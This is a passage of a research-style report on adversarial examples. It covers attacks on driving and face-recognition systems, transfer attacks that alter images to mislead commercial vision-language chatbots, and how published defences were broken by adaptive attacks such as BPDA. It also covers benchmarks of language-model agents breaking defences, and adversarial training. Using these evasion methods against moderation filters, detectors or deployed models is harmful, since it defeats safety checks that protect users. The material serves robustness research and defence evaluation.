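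Of 121 people who saw images from the study, only 21% thought the generated picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign, and 41% thought the generated picture was likely to appear in daily life. Against research detectors, the fake stop sign succeeded 85.4% of the time in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

The road test measured what appeared on the dashboard but not whether the car braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator. Their fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds of fake sign never did. The car recognised the earlier kinds only at close range, too late for them to affect its driving.

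### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

A self-driving car combines detections over time, plans a route and controls the steering and brakes, so an error in one part may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused the detector to miss objects in over 70% of cases but did not affect the behaviour of the complete driving system. It also cites patches on the road surface that caused an automated lane-keeping system to steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

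Whether an attack works on several systems also depends on the attacker's goal. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared three driving programs in a simulator. Attacks that made the vehicle stop often worked on all three, while attacks with other goals, such as steering it off course, needed more tailoring to each program.

Attacks on steering can work outside a simulator with enough tailoring. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers showed a sequence of patterns on a phone screen to a test vehicle programmed to go straight. The vehicle followed the attacker's sequence of turns in every run at both test locations. The vehicle was a research platform, so the result doesn't show that a production car would respond the same way.

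### Face recognition

Attacks on face recognition now also use methods other than printed glasses. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes patterns on a phone screen that stop a system from recognising the person, and reports success against commercial online services and a real camera. *Ghost Attack* (2026) places a reflected image between the face and the camera, a technique based on a nineteenth-century stage illusion. The attack had high success rates against five open-source recognition models and could also evade software that looks for disguised or blended faces.

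*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out that physical attacks on face recognition often require equipment, specially made objects or a design tailored to one person. These requirements make the attacks harder to use widely, but they would matter less to someone with a strong reason to get past one particular camera.

### Chatbots that accept pictures

People can now ask general-purpose vision-language models questions about pictures. An attacker who uploads an image file again controls its pixels, but usually doesn't have the model's weights. Most attacks on these models therefore rely on transfer. The attacker alters a picture until several open models represent it much as they would a different picture, then submits it to the commercial model.

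Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered pictures to try to make three commercial models describe a different target image. To find the areas that most affected a model's answers, they covered parts of the original picture and asked the model to describe what remained. They then concentrated their changes in those areas. The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs of images.

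| L∞ budget | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The largest budget, 16/255, is four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and at that limit the attack usually failed. An attack counted as successful if another language model rated the two descriptions' similarity at only 0.3 out of 1. At 16/255, the model's description included all three keywords chosen for the target image in only 22%, 17% and 13% of cases. But an attack that fails to produce the target description may still make the model describe the picture wrongly, and these figures don't count such errors.

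Robustness varies widely between models and attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier transfer attack succeeded only 20% of the time at the largest budget, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look much safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared small models from two generations, using an attack on both pictures and their captions. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but only 33% of the time against GPT-5 Nano and 47% against GPT-5 Mini.

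More recent models are also vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested six commercial models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the hardest to fool, but the paper's attack still succeeded against them 60% to 61% of the time. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, every attack in the comparison was weak against these two models. Companies update their services without notice, so success rates can change after a test.

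### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described above as demonstrations. An attack counts as an incident only if someone uses it for their own ends against a system in use. Published lists don't always separate the two. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and noted that in some of them academics had attacked a real product without malice.

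In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service where an attacker could succeed only by making a change nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which works in any light, from any angle and against any model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

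Real attackers often have much more freedom than a perturbation budget allows. People who illegally stream boxing matches evade copyright filters by cropping the video or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the lower quality. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny responsibility. A fake road sign disguised as an advertisement has the same advantage even though drivers can see it, because it only has to look unsuspicious.

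In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of computed attacks in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose commercial detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a smaller group more closely and found that these pages used tricks known for decades.

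Some of those pages fit this report's definition of an adversarial example, since their makers designed them to evade a detector while still deceiving people. But Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to ordinary changes that its developers hadn't foreseen. These attackers benefited more from cases missing from the training data than from carefully computed changes to cases the data included.

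Deployed systems can also be hard to attack with repeated queries. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, some of which didn't use machine learning, and the first layers were meant to block large-scale attempts. Spammers might not get an immediate response, so they wouldn't know which change had worked. An attacker's skill and time matter as well. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

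This evidence can't rule out computed attacks, because a successful attack may leave no sign of how the attacker found it. Apruzzese and colleagues can't yet prove that any real attackers compute gradients, but they accept that some may. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of any concrete evidence that an intruder has used gradients.

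But computed attacks have become cheaper. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid 15 to 21 cents per image to query the commercial models while preparing their attack. A version that queried only an open model incurred no fees, took about six minutes per image and still succeeded 64% to 93% of the time at the largest budget. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that transferred images could also cause failures in image moderation, where people already have a motive to evade the filter. Attackers may therefore start using such methods where cropping or other simple tricks no longer work.

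## Defences that were published and then broken

A defence can score well in a test without making the classifier more robust. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the search missed one, and robust accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Many published defences only made the search harder. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later tests showed to be ineffective.

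### How a defence hides its errors

Some defences leave the classifier's errors in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, which researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a defence tries to remove small changes by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the slope of the loss at 100 is zero and PGD leaves a pixel with that value unchanged. The attack fails, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. A budget of 8 lets the attacker raise the value to 108, which rounds to 112. The network's input then changes by 16, twice as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

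Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how an attacker can substitute a usable gradient. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the image forwards through the real defence. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one that gives similar results. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

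∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Here g is the rounding and f is the network. In the example, the attacker computes the slope at 96 and applies it to the pixel at 100. If the slope is positive, four steps of 2 take the pixel to 108, and the rounded value jumps from 96 to 112 on the way. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps than usual.

Other defences add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. The attacker can get around this by averaging many gradients, the same method used to make the printed turtle look like a rifle from many angles. For example, if the true slope at a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 5, a single measurement has the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 100 measurements has the right sign 98% of the time.

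Randomness can also cause errors. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that one randomised classifier mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could fool it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

### Distillation and detectors

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, an early defence that cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first. They divided the logits by a large constant during training and removed the division afterwards, which left the final network with unusually large logits.

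The large logits explain the result. If the correct class's logit leads the others by 5 in an ordinary network, the other classes still get a small probability, and cross-entropy has a usable slope. If the lead grows to 500, their probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer will usually round to zero, and the slope becomes zero too. The 2015 paper reported that distillation could shrink gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and presented this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

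Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified a standard attack by scaling the logits back down before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their attacks built directly on the logits succeeded every time.

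Some researchers then tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed. Carlini and Wagner also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Against these, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

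One of the ten methods trained a separate network D to give a positive score to adversarial images and a negative score to normal ones. On MNIST it was 98% accurate against an attack that ignored it. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

(D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where the Z(x)ⱼ are the original network's logits. If the highest logit is 10 and D gives 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D gives −0.2, it scores 8 and the original label stands. An attack that makes this combined classifier answer "7" has therefore also got past the detector. It succeeded on every image, and the changes were only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

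### Defences from leading conferences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner next examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. They could not disprove the claims of the other two, which used forms of adversarial training.

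One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. An attack using BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

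Another defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros in a random position. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought it computationally impossible to attack all sizes and positions. A later attack averaged the gradient over a random sample of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Few defence papers in 2017 tried adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences. They defeated all 13 using only well-known techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

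One of the 13 defences added random noise to each image and rejected it if the logits changed in an unusual way. This test detects ordinary attacks because they produce either very confident mistakes or mistakes that noise easily undoes. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal photograph from another class and altered the image until its logits matched the photograph's. The defence detected at most 17% of these images, and none after the researchers also averaged over the noise.

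### Ten years of JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it might also discard an attacker's changes. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested this in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They used FGSM to attack an ImageNet classifier with 58% accuracy on clean images, then compressed the attacked images.

| Size of change | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after attack and compression |
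|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression undid much of the damage from the smallest changes. It did more than add noise, because accuracy fell to 7% when the researchers took the pixel changes it had made and shuffled them around the image. They concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, since it failed against larger changes that people could still barely see. Their attack also didn't account for the compression. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed JPEG with an attack that did, by treating compression as a step that does nothing, as with the rounding above.

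Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked images after compression instead of before. This is realistic where a service compresses pictures before an attacker can access them. They argue that compression moves an image closer to a wrong label. In tests on 100 correctly labelled images, the share of points near each image that also got the right label fell as compression increased.

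For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the paper reports 23.4% accuracy under FGSM alone, 8.5% when images were compressed before the attack and 45.9% when they were compressed after it. The size of the effect is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives 10.0% for FGSM alone at the same stated budget. Under PGD, compressing first instead raised this network's accuracy from almost zero to 4.7%. Results were more consistent across six adversarially trained networks, where compressing first lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points, although compression also lowers accuracy somewhat without an attack. The study gives good reason not to count on compression as a defence, but weaker evidence that it generally helps attackers.

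### A standard test and its limits

Researchers used to choose their own attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps, which made it hard to compare defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a defence fails on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the DLR loss and targets nine wrong labels in turn. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the black-box Square attack.

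The variety of attacks matters because a defence can stop one attack and not another. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% against APGD with DLR loss. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original, which had taken far more computation.

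AutoAttack made results comparable, and RobustBench uses it to rank defences. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it can't adapt to a defence that hides its gradient in a new way. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test.

K-winners-take-all is a defence designed to block attacks that use gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest activations, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer keeps one activation out of two, and their values are 5.00 and 4.99. The layer passes on 5.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two values, it passes on 0 and 5.00 instead. Such jumps occur throughout the network, and the gradient misses them because it describes only the short stretches in between.

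The table gives the results for the version on RobustBench, a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| Attacks in the original paper | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with DLR | 32.34% |
| Square | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (the four above combined) | 18.50% |
| APGD with cross-entropy, plus 30 restarts of Square | 7.40% |

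FAB failed on every image, while Square, which needs no gradients, did better than every attack that uses them. Running Square more often lowered the measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, and even that may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defence on a different network, a ResNet-18 that also had adversarial training. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, from the 50.0% that the defence's inventors had reported.

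Large corrections like this are rare on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. Only five of its 99 entries have a best known robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. Most entries use adversarial training, which doesn't usually mask gradients, but some may also have held up because nobody has designed an attack for them. Even small corrections can change the ranking. A network with an added step called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, just behind a network with 73.71%.

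### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a new kind of defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The network receives several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. The defence also takes a separate prediction from each of many layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these predictions and then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the result. The paper reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

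Another encouraging sign was that when the researchers started from a blank image and changed it to raise the score of a class, they got a recognisable picture of that class, as had previously happened with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the defence's original test was strong enough. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one in only 60% of cases. They then trained the defence with its published code and built a stronger attack step by step, testing it on 100 images at a budget of 8/255.

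| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when the attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier network, and transferred the resulting images to the original network. CrossMax had been hiding the gradient. The recognisable pictures were genuine, but they were not evidence that the network was robust.

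The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its own limit on changes to the image. It ran up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a further change of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the error and corrected their results. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

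Fort, one of the defence's inventors, reported a preliminary result of over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. The audience saw only two images and had few labels to choose from, so this doesn't show how often it happens, but it suggests that a change of 8/255 may sometimes be enough to alter what people see in a 32 by 32 pixel image.

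### Can AI agents break defences?

Breaking a defence takes expert time, so many defences never get an independent test. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark to see whether language models could do this work. They found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code but could get the code running for only 46. The benchmark contains 51 real implementations from those papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language model agent counted as breaking a defence if its attack cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

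The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. Performance on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code.

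The earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Many failures came from software problems, but the agent also never found a way around masked gradients. These results are for 2025 models, and later agents may do much better.

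### How to read a robustness score

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

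None of these could happen if the gradient attack were working properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on how much to change an image could replace the whole picture, so the attack should always succeed. But a defence can avoid all five signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it was never meant to be.

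A defence has to withstand every attack within the budget, so one successful method is enough to break it. The same CIFAR-10 network from "Ensemble everything everywhere" scored anywhere from 62% to 11% depending on the attack. A defence's score is therefore only as informative as the best attack tried on it, and the same is true of a reward model's score. Adversarial training has held up much better under this kind of testing, as the next section describes.

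## Adversarial training and certified guarantees

Most of the broken defences left the classifier's errors in place and only made them harder to find. Adversarial training searches for errors while the network is learning and corrects those it finds. This makes errors rarer but doesn't guarantee that none remain near a given image. Other methods can guarantee this, but only for smaller changes to the image or with a large loss of accuracy.

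### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case loss on an image were small enough, no attack within the budget could change its label. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop estimates it with PGD:

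1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Attack the network with several steps of PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Change the weights to reduce this loss, then repeat with a new batch.

The attack has to start again for every batch because each change to the weights can create new errors. Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

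The extra gradient steps add a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, because calculating the gradient for the weights takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs only the gradient for the pixels. Seven PGD steps and a weight update therefore take about 17, almost six times as many as an ordinary training step. The paper's version has ten PGD steps and a more complicated loss, and takes about nine times as many.

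Training on a one-step attack such as FGSM takes much less computation than training on a many-step attack such as PGD. But when Mądry and colleagues tried this with a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers call this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting, and it still affects fast training methods. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast set-up its authors knew of avoided collapse only half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided it and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy. Under a second strong attack, their accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that achieved by training with many-step attacks.

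Robustness also takes a larger network, because the classifier's boundary has to avoid the whole box of altered copies around each training image instead of just passing between the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

### From 44% to 74%

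Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a small drop compared with those of most defences of the time. The highest figure on the leaderboard is now 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images.

Several changes contributed to this increase. Their effects can be estimated separately because some leaderboard entries differ mainly in one respect. Most networks in the table are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width.

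| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, 2017–2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 44.04% | 58.04% |
| Extra real photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| ResNet-18 replaced by WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% | 66.10% |
| Better synthetic images, but half as many | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% | 70.69% |
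| Smaller network, more training images | Amount of computation | 70.69% | 71.59% |

These gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The comparisons for photographs and network size are the cleanest because each uses two entries from the same paper. The comparison for synthetic images is less clean because the training recipes also differed.

Better training methods made the largest difference in the table without using any new images. One of them, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy differ. It reached 53.08% with the same network as Mądry and colleagues and a very slightly smaller budget.

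The synthetic images come from generative models trained on CIFAR-10, so RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data. They still help, which fits the evidence that robustness takes more examples than ordinary accuracy does. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million and reused some, for a total of 500 million training examples. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven synthetic images. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, also above the previous record.

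*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still describes the 73.71% result as first on the leaderboard. That month another method appeared to beat it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter, both during adversarial training and afterwards. Their best network reached 74.32% under AutoAttack with about half as many parameters as the 73.71% network and a sixth as many synthetic images.

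But when the attack averaged its gradients over the random noise, accuracy fell to 73.00%. The clean accuracy of 90.12% was also lower than the record network's. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks some of the gradient, although their network still did better than an unfiltered one under an attack they designed to get around the masking.

The benefit for smaller networks may be less than their comparison suggests. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images, they report 64.4% robust accuracy without the filter and noise, and 70.9% with them under the averaging attack. RobustBench lists a similar network without the filter at 67.31%. Using that figure as the baseline would cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.6.

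Robust accuracy is much lower when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network with 75.22% clean accuracy. A network of the same design, from the same paper, reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both were trained with 50 million synthetic images.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four strong adversarially trained networks on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The perturbation budget is 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

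| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |

### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws to predict how far this approach could go. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with

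L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. Both B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two image sets that the researchers had not used to fit it.

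The formula suggests increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, a developer should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, did about one point better.

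Even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record network took just over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of the largest experiment. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same kind of training. Better methods raised robust accuracy by 14 points between 2017 and 2022 without extra images, and similar advances could change the constants in the formula.

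### Attacks that change what people see

The ceiling near 90% may partly reflect a flaw in the test, because attacks within the budget sometimes change what people see in an image. Fort had argued this from two examples. Bartoldson and colleagues checked it by having three members of their team and GPT-4 label all 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network.

The people labelled about 64% of these attacked images correctly. They did considerably better on the unaltered versions, so poor image quality alone can't explain their mistakes. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling predicted by the scaling law, but the match could be a coincidence because the forecast extends so far and so few people took part.

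The researchers classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of that class.

Attacks on robust networks are more likely to change features that people also use, because these networks mostly ignore non-robust features.

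Leaving out the invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. So more than a quarter of the network's recorded errors may not be real errors, but it still does much worse than people on the valid images. Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong label.

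### What robustness costs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary, or clean, images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The record network's clean accuracy of 93.68% is about six points below that of the best ordinary classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes this loss as a common trade-off.

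Combining the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one can recover much of this loss. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. It gains almost eight points on ordinary images and loses less than one under attack, but every prediction requires running both networks.

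Another problem is overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues found that a network can resist attacks on nearly all its training images and still be fooled by attacks on many new ones. Developers can limit this by testing the network against attacks on held-out images after each pass through the training data and keeping the version that performs best.

The protection is also mostly limited to the kind and size of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed that budget. Some decline is unavoidable, because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image plain grey, but the drop began well below 0.5. Stalder and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. It can also make networks rely more on backgrounds, as described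 in the section on accidental correlations.

### Do robustness and accuracy have to conflict?

Some researchers have argued that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, trace this argument to Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed a task with two classes in which no linear classifier can be accurate both with and without an attack. For a similar task, Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier satisfies

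(error under attack) + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive number γ. If γ were ½, for example, a classifier with an ordinary error of 1% would have an error of at least 90% under attack. Nakkiran argued that the conflict came from using classifiers that were too simple, and that a more complex one could do well on both measures.

Morris and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which a classifier can divide the space of images in any way at all. They compared two classifiers for a task with two classes. One is the most accurate classifier possible on unaltered data, and the other makes the fewest errors under attacks of size ε. They proved that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most

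C√ε, or Cε if the boundary is smooth enough,

where C is a constant that depends on the data. Reducing the budget to a quarter therefore halves the first limit and quarters the second. As the budget shrinks, the robust classifier approaches the most accurate one.

This rules out a large conflict at small enough budgets, but it doesn't settle what happens at 8/255. The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but not how many images are classified differently as a result. In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine measurement, even the best robust classifier has to ignore the fine one, which lowers clean accuracy from 99% to 84%. The conflict here comes from the data and the size of the budget, so a more flexible classifier wouldn't help.

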